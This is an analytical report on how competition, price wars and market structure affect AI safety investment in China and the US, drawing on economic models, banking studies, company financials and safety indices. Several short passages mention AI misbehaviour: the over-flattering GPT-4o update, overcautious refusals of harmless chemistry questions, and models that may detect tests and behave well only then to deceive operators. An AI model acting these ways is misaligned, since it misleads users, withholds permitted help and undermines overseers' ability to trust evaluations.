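Economists saw early on that competition could improve safety as well as harm it, because customers can leave a careless developer. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, thought that developers in a concentrated market might take fuller account of safety risks because rivals would not be hurrying them. But they also thought these developers would face less pressure to offer good quality, including safety, so regulators would have to apply that pressure.

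### Safety as a way to cut costs

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. In its example, travel agencies use the same model to answer customers. The model lowers each agency's running costs but occasionally gives unqualified advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation or brings a penalty. The provider bears none of these losses.

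The provider first decides how much safety training data to collect. Each agency then bargains with the provider over a fee, adds safety data of its own and decides how much to sell. The provider's data help every agency. An agency's own data help only that agency, but suit its business better. Its cost per sale, apart from fees and the purchase of data, is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's data and k is the agency's own. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, allows for the poorer fit of the provider's data, and β is how quickly accidents fall as data accumulate. The cost a would remain even with perfect training, and b is the avoidable cost of accidents before anyone adds data.

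An agency keeps adding data until the next item costs as much as it saves. If λ is the price of an item and A is the profit an agency gains when its cost per sale falls by one unit, the agency stops adding data when its total safety level, k + n^ρ, reaches (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Competition affects safety spending through A. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. It ignores the profit those agencies lose, which a cartel would count, so it spends more on safety than a cartel would choose for it. With m agencies whose products are similar to degree γ (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), A is (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times the cartel's equivalent.

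The table applies Tsoy's formulas with γ = 0.5 and β = 1 to a case in which the agencies still buy some data themselves. The level each of two competing agencies chooses is set to 100.

| Competing agencies | Safety level each one chooses | Level that maximises joint profit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 93 | 72 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 2.0 |

Ten agencies exceed the cartel's level by much more than two do, but each of the ten is less safe than either of the two. A smaller agency has fewer sales, so the same reduction in accidents per sale saves it less money. With ten agencies, the avoidable accident cost per sale is 50 per cent higher than with two. The industry still spends more in total, because each agency pays for its own data. In this model, competition therefore raises safety only relative to what the same number of firms would do if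 they cooperated.

The provider, by contrast, profits from safety only through its fee, and bargaining gives it only part of what the agencies save. If it gets half, charges a flat subscription and has ρ = 0.5, it collects a quarter of the data that would maximise joint profit, as long as the agencies still add data of their own. The agencies would gain if they all paid the provider to collect more, but each one bargains alone. Charging by the token makes the shortfall worse, because agencies sell less when the fee rises with use, which leaves less for the provider to share in.

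Providers invest more in safety when they have many customers, because they can charge more agencies for the same safety data. In an extension with several providers, however, Tsoy finds that a rival's offer lets an agency bargain for a lower fee but leaves safety investment unchanged. This result requires agencies to face some cost of switching providers. Without that cost, providers would cut prices until none made a profit, and they would leave the market.

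Chinese developers are in the provider's position, so the model does not imply that a dozen of them would do more safety work than three. The model also covers only small errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

### Releasing early or waiting

A developer can also improve safety by testing a model for longer before release. Choi and colleagues study this choice for two firms over two periods. Each firm's technology may be unsafe. If a firm releases it in the first period, everybody learns whether it is safe, and an unsafe product causes harm before the firm withdraws it. If the firm waits, it can test privately and release in the second period. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market when the other arrives, provided its product proves safe.

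An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a safe product earns 100 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, an unsafe one costs it 175, and each product has a 40 per cent chance of being unsafe. The expected value of releasing at once is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 175 = −10 in the first period. If private tests are perfect, the firms learn nothing extra from an early release, so waiting would maximise their combined profit.

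Now suppose the first firm to release keeps 70 per cent of the market. If both products are safe, being first is worth an extra 20 in the second period, because the firm earns 70 instead of 50. If the two technologies are unrelated, both are safe with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent, so the expected gain is 7.2, which is not enough to justify an early loss of 10. But if the other firm also releases early, the two share the market and the loss, so each loses only 5. Each firm will then release early if it expects the other to, and wait otherwise.

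If the technologies share the same flaws, either both are safe or neither is. The chance that both are safe rises to 60 per cent and the expected gain rises to 12, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. Similar technology makes the race worse because, if one firm's product is safe, its competitor's is too, so the competitor will stay in the market, which is when a head start is worth most. This is relevant to China because developers there build on one another's published designs and may well inherit the same weaknesses.

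Similarity can also make firms wait. Suppose that two firms have identical technologies, that private tests catch only three unsafe products in four, and that the chance of a product being unsafe is 49 per cent. If only one firm releases early, it can expect to earn 1 over the two periods, while the other can expect 15 because it learns from the first firm's release whether its own product is safe. Each firm does better by waiting whatever the other does, so both wait and earn 7 each, although they would earn 8 each if both released early.

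Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only for maximizing the firms' joint profit. They also find that society does best when nobody releases in the first period, provided that a catastrophe would do enough harm to society and later profits don't count for much more than early ones. Waiting for someone else to fail can therefore be safer. The model has only two firms, so it cannot show what happens when a third or a tenth developer joins, and it leaves out spending on safety.

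### What makes safety pay

In both models, firms take care because they lose something when their products fail. For this to happen in a real market, buyers must be able to tell which products are safer, at the latest when one fails. Either the buyer must suffer the harm, or a court or regulator must make the seller pay for it. The seller must also expect enough future profit to be worth protecting.

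Having more competitors gives a disappointed buyer more alternatives, but it does little to help the buyer judge safety, and it usually reduces the profit each seller can expect.

All three conditions held reasonably well in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively. Users complained, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised fixes, some of them due the same day. *Don't rely on a race to the top* treats this kind of pressure as real but does not consider a "race to the top" sufficient. Anthropic popularised that term for the idea that a leading developer which makes safety a selling point will force others to match it.

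If buyers do not bear the harm, the size of the penalty matters. Choi and colleagues find that a single firm will time its release as society would want if it pays D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm and C is the customers' benefit as a multiple of the firm's profit. If customers gain twice as much as the firm, it should pay a third of the harm. If it had to pay for all of the harm, it would be too cautious, because it earns only part of the benefit.

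Who formally pays for accidents may matter less. Tsoy finds that if a regulator moved some of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider would raise its fees to cover the cost, and safety would stay the same. Adding new liability increases safety if better training can prevent most accidents. Otherwise it mainly reduces the profits that fund safety work.

### Banks with little to lose

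Economists have studied the connection between profit and caution mostly in banking. The value of a bank's licence, called its charter value, is high when the bank has few competitors, and a bank that fails loses the licence. American banks lost much of this value in the 1960s and 1970s as competition increased, and the economist Michael Keeley asked in 1990 whether they had also become more reckless. He measured charter value by comparing the market value of a bank's assets with their value in its accounts. Banks with less charter value held less capital against losses. They also paid more interest on large deposits that the government did not fully insure, a sign that these depositors thought them riskier.

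Deposit insurance helps to explain the result. Most depositors get their money back if a bank fails, so they have little reason to look for a careful one, and the insurance fund bears much of the loss. The main restraint on the bank's risk-taking is then the prospect of losing its own future business. An AI developer whose failures mostly hurt strangers is in a similar position.

Later economists challenged Keeley's conclusion. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, reviewed the evidence and called it "mixed". They also pointed out that banks compete for borrowers as well as for deposits. Competition lowers the interest on loans, so borrowers are less likely to go bankrupt and have less reason to gamble on risky projects, which can make the banks' loans safer. Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007), in *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*,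 tested this on about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries. In both samples, banks that faced more competition were less likely to fail.

Both effects may be real. Lower interest rates make loans safer, but they also reduce the income that covers losses from failed loans. Martinez-Miera and Repullo's 2010 model includes both effects, and in it adding banks can first reduce the risk of bank failure and then increase it. Havránek and Žigraiová, in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little overall relationship between competition and stability. The results depended partly on how researchers defined each. Decades of data on thousands of banks have not produced a clear answer, so a comparison of two countries' AI developers is unlikely to produce one.

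The argument about borrowers may not apply to AI. The closest equivalent would be that cheaper AI models leave customers more money to spend on their own safety work. But in Tsoy's model, a lower fee does not change how much safety the agencies buy, because they already buy as much safety as pays for itself.

### Milk that passed the test

In 2008, infant formula contaminated with melamine, an industrial chemical, made about 294,000 Chinese children ill. Nearly 52,000 went to hospital, and the authorities linked six deaths to the formula. Few buyers care more about safety than parents feeding a baby, and these parents had many brands to choose from.

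Buyers could not see what was in the milk powder, and dairies did not measure protein directly. They estimated the protein in raw milk from its nitrogen content. Milk protein is about 16 per cent nitrogen and melamine about 67 per cent, so a gram of melamine passed for roughly four grams of protein. A supplier could water down the milk and add melamine to restore the reading. Honest suppliers had higher costs, and their milk looked no better. Price competition therefore rewarded cheating that the test could not detect, a problem that also appears in vehicle-emissions testing.

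Government inspectors found melamine in infant formula from 22 of 109 producers. The prospect of future profit had not been enough to protect customers, even at the largest companies. Sanlu, one of the country's biggest formula makers, had a valuable brand to protect, but it did not warn the public until months after it received complaints. It was bankrupt by the end of the year. A company that hopes to keep a failure secret may take risks that look foolish afterwards.

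Buyers also punished firms that had not been found selling contaminated products. Bai, Gazze and Wang compared the exports of Chinese dairy firms before and after the scandal. Export revenue fell by 84 per cent at firms with contaminated products, relative to the national trend for industry. The effect on other dairy firms was 64 per cent as large, and firms that inspectors had cleared did no better than uninspected firms. Foreign buyers evidently did not trust the inspections. If buyers judge a whole country's products together, a firm gets only part of the reward for being careful.

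The scandal shows that keen buyers, many rivals and ruinous penalties can fail to make a product safe if nobody can observe the danger in time. It does not show that a less crowded dairy industry would have been safer, because most of the 109 producers faced the same competition and passed the inspection.

### From banned content to weapons

When a chatbot produces political content that the Chinese state bans, the failure is unusually visible. A user can photograph the answer and share it within minutes, and officials know which company to call. Buyers would not punish the developer, since the user may have wanted the answer. But the state holds the developer responsible, and the developer can lose the filing it needs to serve the public.

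This penalty should be more effective when developers are closely matched. A developer whose service goes offline for a month may lose its users permanently if ten other chatbots are about as capable. Companies such as Alibaba and Tencent also have large businesses outside AI that depend on official goodwill. Competition and regulation both encourage this kind of safety, so developers probably spend more on it.

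Business customers can also see some of the mistakes that hurt them. A bank notices when its chatbot quotes the wrong interest rate, and it can switch to another developer. It is less likely to notice that a model reveals confidential data slightly too readily until someone exploits the weakness.

Helping someone build a weapon meets almost none of the conditions under which competition raises spending on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes how AI might let one motivated person do what used to take a team of experts. That person is the user and does not want a safer model. The victims are strangers who did not choose the model, and investigators may be unable to prove which model helped, especially if the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer.

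The prospect of losing future profit is also a weak restraint on developers when the possible harm is very large. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs 1 trillion yuan. The expected harm is 100 million yuan a year, so society should be willing to spend up to that much each year to prevent it. But a developer worth 10 billion yuan can lose no more than that, so even if a court held it fully responsible, its expected loss would be only 1 million yuan a year, or 1 per cent of the expected harm.

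Competition can even work against this kind of safety, because customers notice its drawbacks but not its benefits. A model that refuses dangerous questions about chemistry will also refuse some harmless ones, and a chemist whose harmless question is refused can switch to another app. The developer cannot show customers the attacks that its refusals prevented. Independent tests could make the benefit visible, but only if they measure the right thing and buyers care about the results.

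Money spent on preventing visible harms may do little to prevent hidden ones. Tsoy extends the model to several kinds of safety, each with its own training data, and finds that firms decide on each separately. In this model, a heavier penalty for banned content would leave spending on weapons safeguards unchanged. Real developers can probably reuse some staff, filters and training methods across these areas, but a filter that recognises a forbidden political slogan will not necessarily recognise a question about growing a virus.

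## What do price wars do to the money available for safety?

Chinese developers have cut their prices sharply twice, in May 2024 and again in May and June 2026. Lower prices leave a developer with less money after it has paid for the computers that run its models. Safety work then has to compete with other spending for what remains, or depend on money from investors or from a parent company's other businesses.

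### Two rounds of cuts

DeepSeek, then a little-known company backed by a hedge fund, set off the first round. In early May 2024 it released DeepSeek-V2 at 1 yuan per million tokens of input (the text a customer sends) and 2 yuan per million tokens of output (the text the model returns). ByteDance soon priced its best model at 0.8 yuan per million tokens, which it described as 99 per cent below the industry average, according to Lim's *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (2024). Alibaba then cut some prices by up to 97 per cent. Its new price was 0.5 yuan per million tokens of input, TechNode reported. Within hours of Alibaba's cut, Baidu made two of its lighter models free for businesses.

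The price cuts of 2026 took different forms. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Xiaomi cut the price of its MiMo V2.5 model by 99 per cent in late May, when DeepSeek also cut prices, and that Tencent cut the price of one of its models by nearly 70 per cent in June. Those models were already on sale, whereas MiniMax halved the price of a series it had only just released. Alibaba's 50 per cent discount on Qwen3.7-Max was a promotion for a midyear shopping festival, and ByteDance's half-price video model was a smaller version of an existing one.

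### Why prices also rose in 2026

Moonshot charges 100 yuan per million output tokens for Kimi K3, more than three times its predecessor's price, according to 证券日报's *词元涨价之后 谁在为AI付费？* (2026). DeepSeek introduced peak-hour pricing for its V4 models, which raised the peak price of a million output tokens from 6 yuan to 27. Z.ai raised its prices three times, and its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that long-term competition on low prices was bad for the industry.

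The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute that tests models, found that the average token price in China rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, using data up to August. CAICT converts each company's way of charging to a common basis, according to 澎湃新闻's *信通院报告：大模型价格回升明显，词元价格翻倍* (2026). The article gives no unit, but the figures fit list prices in yuan per million tokens.

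The average price can double even if most models get cheaper. In a hypothetical market where nine models cost 5 yuan each and a tenth costs 90, the average is 13.5 yuan, close to CAICT's figure for 2026, although nine of the ten cost less than the 2025 average. 证券日报 describes a similar split, in which the leading models became much more expensive while small and basic ones did not.

Z.ai's own prices moved in both directions. Its average price had doubled since January, but in August it released a much cheaper model, GLM-5.3-Flash. The new model was a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2 and performed better, according to Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). A customer happy with GLM-5.2 could therefore get the same work done for a tenth of the money.

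Demand for the best models had changed too. Businesses increasingly use agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks such as writing and testing software. An agent may use 10 to 100 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary conversation. China used about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December. A company that relies on an agent every day cares more than a hobbyist does about whether it works, and is less likely to leave over the price.

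Near parity probably affects prices more than the number of developers does. In June, when most of the cuts happened, Bank of America analysts described "limited capability gaps" between Chinese developers. In July, with about as many developers competing, Moonshot pulled ahead of most of the others with the model for which it now charges 100 yuan. A shortage of computing power could also explain some of the price increases, and DeepSeek's higher prices at busy times suggest that it does.

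### Filters and tests

Falling prices affect two kinds of safety cost differently. One kind recurs with every token, such as the cost of running an output filter, a second and usually smaller model that reads each answer and blocks it if it contains something forbidden or dangerous. If a filter cost 0.1 yuan per million tokens to run, it would take 0.1 per cent of Kimi K3's price of 100 yuan, but 12.5 per cent of ByteDance's 2024 price of 0.8 yuan.

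The filter takes a much larger share of the money the developer has left after paying to run the model. If that money is a quarter of the price, the same filter uses 4 per cent of it at a price of 10 yuan and 40 per cent at 1 yuan.

Other costs are fixed. Before a release, a developer may pay for red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model do harm so that the developer can correct the model. Red-teaming costs the same whether the developer then sells a billion tokens or a quadrillion.

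How a price cut affects both kinds of cost depends on why the price fell. The table shows an imaginary developer that sells half a trillion tokens a day, a thousandth of China's total use in June, and wants to pay for a test costing 10 million yuan. All prices and costs in the table are invented and given in yuan per million tokens.

| | Price | Cost of running the model | Cost of the filter | Left over | Days of sales needed to pay for the test |
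|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 10 | 7 | 0.10 | 2.90 | 7 |
| Price falls by 25 per cent, costs stay the same | 7.50 | 7 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 50 |
| Price and all costs fall by 80 per cent | 2 | 1.40 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 34 |

A 25 per cent price cut that comes out of the developer's margin leaves less money for safety than an 80 per cent cut that comes from better engineering. The filter is also a model, so the same engineering can make it cheaper to run, and in the last row it still takes 1 per cent of the price. The test costs the same as before, so after the 80 per cent cut the developer has to sell about five times as many tokens to pay for it.

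The developer may also have less time to earn back the cost of each test. Model update cycles in China have shortened from about three months to between four and six weeks, according to industry representatives quoted by TechNode. At that pace, the developer in the second row of the table would have to pay for its next test before it had earned enough to cover the last one.

Z.ai's main model has changed more slowly, with six versions in about 11 months, but even a small update can make old test results unreliable. GLM-5.3 has the same design and size as GLM-5.2 and differs only in a month of further training. Z.ai reports that the share of real coding jobs the model completed rose by more than 50 per cent as a result. It also reports that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of skill with software vulnerabilities. A developer of models with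 such skills has more to test before each release than a developer of customer-service chatbots.

The total fixed cost of testing rises with the number of developers. If each release needs a test costing 10 million yuan, three developers pay 30 million for a round of releases and twelve pay 120 million. The burden is also uneven, since 10 million yuan is about 0.2 per cent of what ByteDance earned from paid model access in the first half of 2026, but about 1 per cent of Z.ai's revenue. The duplication has some value, because twelve teams looking for weaknesses may find more than three would, but only if they share what they find.

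Competition over speed puts separate pressure on filters. CAICT and more than ten leading companies have set a performance standard for services sold to businesses, which requires at least 55 tokens a second, a first token within 0.9 seconds, and a success rate of at least 99.9 per cent. A filter that reads part of an answer before the customer sees it uses up some of those 0.9 seconds. The models that CAICT monitors already took 1.26 seconds on average in August, up from 0.78 in 2025. *全国首个Token服务性能监测平台发布* (经济参考报, 2026) reported that CAICT promised to improve security safeguards when it opened its monitoring platform in June, but the published standard gives developers no credit for a slower, safer service.

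### What Z.ai and MiniMax earn and spend

Most Chinese developers are private or belong to much larger companies, so the best financial evidence comes from two specialist developers listed in Hong Kong. The figures for the second, MiniMax, come mainly from its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service, which for a developer is mostly computing. The costs of research and of training new models are not subtracted.

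| | Z.ai, first half of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2026 | MiniMax, first half of 2025 | MiniMax, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (million) | 191 yuan | 954 yuan | $30.4 | $116.6 |
| Gross profit (million) | 95 yuan | 252 yuan | $3.7 | $20.8 |
| Gross profit as a share of revenue (per cent) | 50.0 | 26.4 | 12.1 | 17.9 |
| Research and development (million) | 1,595 yuan | 2,131 yuan | $124 | $297 |
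| Research and development as a multiple of revenue | 8.4 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 |

Z.ai's margin is falling mainly because its business has changed, rather than because of a price war. In early 2025 it earned most of its money by installing models on customers' own computers, which was profitable. It now earns 86.5 per cent of its revenue from selling access to its models over the internet, where margins are lower. The gross margin on that business rose from −0.4 per cent to 24.6 per cent, according to 李 (2026), in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*.

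MiniMax's gross margin was higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but lower than in the second half of 2025. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives revenue of $79.0 million and gross profit of $20.1 million for the whole of 2025. Subtracting the first-half figures leaves a gross margin of about 34 per cent for the second half. The margin then fell to 18 per cent in the next six months. Price cuts may have contributed, but MiniMax's half-price offer came near the end of those six months, so it can explain only a small part of the fall.

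Neither company reports safety spending separately in its income statement. Spending on red-teaming and safety training is probably part of research and development, which also includes the far larger cost of training models. The cost of running filters probably counts as a cost of sales. Z.ai says it is improving its models in four areas: data, an intermediate stage of training, algorithms, and engineering. Safety is not one of them, though some of the training data may well be for safety. There is therefore no direct measurement of how price cuts affect safety budgets at any Chinese developer.

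The accounts suggest that these companies protect research when money is short. Z.ai increased research and development spending by 34 per cent while cutting sales and marketing by 15 per cent and administration by 44 per cent. MiniMax more than doubled its research spending and cut sales and marketing by 18 per cent. Safety researchers may have benefited if they are paid from the research budget, but staff who handle complaints or compliance may come under administration.

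Higher prices did not obviously help safety either. Z.ai's average price for online access to its models roughly doubled during 2026. Its gross profit in the first half rose by about 156 million yuan from a year earlier, which covered less than a third of the 537 million yuan increase in its research and development spending. 虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) makes the same comparison and concludes that Z.ai has not yet shown that its sales can pay for its computing and research. A developer in this position could easily spend all the extra money from a price rise on its next model.

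### Money from elsewhere

Gross profit pays for so little of the research at either company that it cannot be what limits safety spending. Six tests at 10 million yuan each would have cost Z.ai a quarter of its gross profit in the first half of 2026, but less than 3 per cent of its research budget. Investors covered the gap between the two. In July Z.ai raised about HK$31.4 billion by selling new shares, enough to cover losses at the first-half rate for about six years. It plans to spend the money on training, computing and product development.

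Investors' valuations of these companies also complicate the comparison with Keeley's banks, which took more risks when they had less future business to lose. Z.ai barely covers its running costs, yet investors valued it at HK$556 billion at the end of August, even after its shares had fallen about 60 per cent from their peak. By that measure it has a lot to lose from a scandal. But the valuation depends on very fast growth, and a company that needs to keep growing may be reluctant to delay a model for another month of tests.

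Platforms such as Alibaba can pay for safety work from their other businesses, so halving the price of a Qwen model need not reduce the budget for testing it. But if a platform sells models at a loss, smaller rivals that specialize in models have to match prices that do not cover their own costs, which may leave them less money for safety work.

Local governments also ease the pressure of low prices on developers by subsidizing customers, who pay less while the developer still receives the full price. Nanjing announced vouchers in October that refund part of what certain AI companies and research institutions spend on tokens, and Beijing plans to include more token services in its vouchers for small businesses.

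Much of the fall in prices reflects real savings, which Wang Yuntao, an engineer at CAICT, describes in 新华每日电讯's *词元该如何定价？* (2026). A model can run only the parts needed for a given question. A provider can reuse earlier calculations and process many customers' requests together. As use grows, the cost of data centres and research is spread over more tokens.

Z.ai reports that its cost of producing a token fell by 80 per cent between the start of the year and August. If its costs had fallen by that much and its prices had doubled for the whole of the first half, its gross margin on internet access would have been about 90 per cent, but it was 24.6 per cent. Much of the improvement probably came late in the half or after it, or applied only to some customers.

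List prices are also a poor guide to what customers pay. Wang cites a test in which some platforms used up to ten times as many tokens as others to run the same model on the same arithmetic puzzle. A provider may also reuse stored calculations for 90 per cent of a customer's input but discount only 10 per cent, which the customer cannot check. A platform can therefore cut its advertised price and recover the money elsewhere. It could also remove a safety filter without most customers noticing, much as the dairies' customers could not tell watered milk from good milk.

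### American developers cut prices too

In August 2026 OpenAI announced price cuts of 80 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for Claude Sonnet 5, according to *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026). Anthropic also launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Claude Fable 5, its most capable model. As in China, the price of the best model held up better than the prices of models with close substitutes.

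The United States has fewer leading AI developers than China, but it has a price war too. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) attributes it to customers switching to cheaper Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens in August were Chinese. Competition among Chinese developers may therefore reduce the money available for safety at OpenAI and Anthropic too. Any such effect would make the two countries look more alike, so a simple comparison between them is less reliable.

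American developers still earn far more per token. CAICT's average for typical foreign models released in 2026 was 117.8 yuan, almost nine times the Chinese average, although the foreign figure covers only new models, which tend to be expensive. In Liu's closer comparison, a million output tokens cost $10 from Claude Sonnet 5 and $4.40 from GLM-5.2. American models also attracted the most spending on OpenRouter in most of nearly 30 task categories. If a thorough safety test costs about the same everywhere, American developers can spread that cost over much larger revenues. They could therefore afford more tests, though they may not run them.

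### Rules against selling below cost

Chinese law already forbids some price wars. The Price Law of 1997 bans companies from selling below cost to drive out competitors or monopolise a market, with exceptions such as clearing old stock. The Anti-Monopoly Law bans dominant companies from selling below cost without a good reason.

Both rules are hard to apply to AI models because "cost" can be defined in very different ways. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai charged more for its services than they cost to provide, so under a narrow definition it was not selling below cost. With research and development included, its revenue covered only about a third of its costs. Under the Price Law, a regulator would also have to prove that the developer meant to drive out rivals, and most developers can say they set low prices because they expect computing to get cheaper or want customers for their cloud services.

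The Anti-Monopoly Law presumes that a company is dominant if it has half of a market. It also presumes that two companies are dominant if they have two-thirds of a market together and at least a tenth each. ByteDance sold just under half of the tokens sold through paid access in 2025, and ByteDance and Alibaba together sold well over two-thirds. The two could contest the presumption by pointing to their many rivals, or by arguing that the regulator had defined the market too narrowly.

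Since 2024 the Chinese leadership has also campaigned against involution, the ruinous competition described earlier. The campaign has focused on solar panels, electric cars and food delivery. In 2025 market regulators summoned the main delivery platforms, including Meituan and Alibaba's Ele.me, over their discounts, so at least two companies that train AI models have already faced the campaign in another business. That summer President Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to invest in AI, computing power and electric cars, but he was objecting to duplicated investment, not the price of tokens.

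Regulators do not appear to have publicly used the pricing laws or the campaign against an AI developer for charging too little. The price rises of 2026 do not seem to have needed an official order either. Wu Qi, a researcher at the Pangoal Institution, a Chinese think tank, described them to 证券日报 as the market correcting itself.

A minimum price would give developers more money per token, particularly the specialists that cannot draw on other businesses. It would also limit their ability to win customers with low prices, so they would have to compete harder on ability and speed. Unless the rule also required them to spend some of the extra money on safety, they might well put it toward a bigger research budget, as Z.ai has done with its larger gross profit.

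## How do Chinese and American developers compare on safety?

Developers rarely publish what they spend on safety, so outsiders judge them by the documents they release and by how their models behave in independent tests. American developers publish far more than Chinese ones. The gap in how their models behave is smaller, and it depends heavily on which American company is being compared.

### Grades for nine companies

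The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the summer edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six categories. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every category. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

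| Company | Overall (points) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind (US) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta (US) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
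| Z.ai (China) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI (US) | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and whether outsiders took part in the testing. Current harms covers benchmark results, privacy, military use and the company's record of accidents. A safety framework is a published document that states what precautions each level of risk would trigger. Existential safety covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance includes the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.

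The five American companies average 1.78 points and the three Chinese ones 0.74. Anthropic and xAI are 2.01 points apart, almost twice the gap between the two countries. The American lead comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while Meta and xAI average 0.99, not far above the Chinese companies.

The gap also varies widely by category. If the letter grades are converted back into points, American companies lead by 1.8 in risk assessment and 1.5 in safety frameworks, but by only 0.1 in current harms, the category that depends most on how models and products have performed. Two American companies did badly in that category. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to "undress" pictures of real people, including minors, and Meta over a $375 million jury finding about children's safety. The three leading American companies still average 2.2 points for current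 harms, compared with 1.4 for the Chinese companies.

In the other categories, the evidence is mainly what companies publish. A developer that tests its models thoroughly but keeps the results private can get the same F as one that does no testing. The institute acknowledges this problem and sent each company a 35-question survey to fill in the gaps. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and they ranked in the bottom four. Not answering lowers a company's score, because answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, but a company with little to report also has less reason to answer.

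The institute's choice of indicators reflects its own views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute gave reviewers a description of China's rules to make the comparison fairer, but in its recommendations it still describes leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

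The index covers only about a quarter of China's leading developers, omitting Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent. The institute chose companies partly from an April 2026 leaderboard.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found published safety results for 31 of the models, only nine of which had them by the day of launch. For 813 it found no safety disclosure of any kind. The releases average about 95 per developer, so most must be small or specialised versions rather than flagship models. Among flagships, the share with published results would probably be higher. Measuring the gap between the two countries would also require the same count for American developers.

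### Tests that outsiders ran

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that researches and advises on AI safety, runs a public risk monitor covering 15 leading developers in China and abroad. It tests their models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop it. Concordia AI measures how much a model could help with something dangerous and how well its safeguards hold, then combines the two into a risk index. A very capable model with good safeguards can therefore get the same score as a weak model with poor ones.

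*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that in the first results, for the third quarter of 2025, 40 per cent of models scored above 80 out of 100 on one measure of safeguards and 20 per cent scored below 60. Only Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models stayed above 80 throughout. The main division was therefore between these two American companies and the other developers, including Google. On a test of honesty, only four models scored above 80.

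Concordia AI found in its report for the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to the May headline in its *AI Safety in China* (2026). One possible reason is that misuse is easier to measure. A developer can ask a model a thousand questions about making poisons, count how many it answers and train it to refuse. It is harder to find out whether a model would deceive its operators, because the model may detect that it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

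In July Concordia AI launched a second version of the monitor, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. More capable models would raise the indices even if their safeguards stayed the same, and changes to the monitor may account for part of the rise. The monitor covers developers in several countries, so a crowded Chinese market does not obviously explain either trend.

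The most detailed outside test of a single Chinese model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek paid for it at a fee agreed in advance but had no say in the tests or findings. Concordia AI compared the model with DeepSeek's April version, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The published summary does not break down the results by language, so it does not show whether the safeguards work equally well in Chinese and English.

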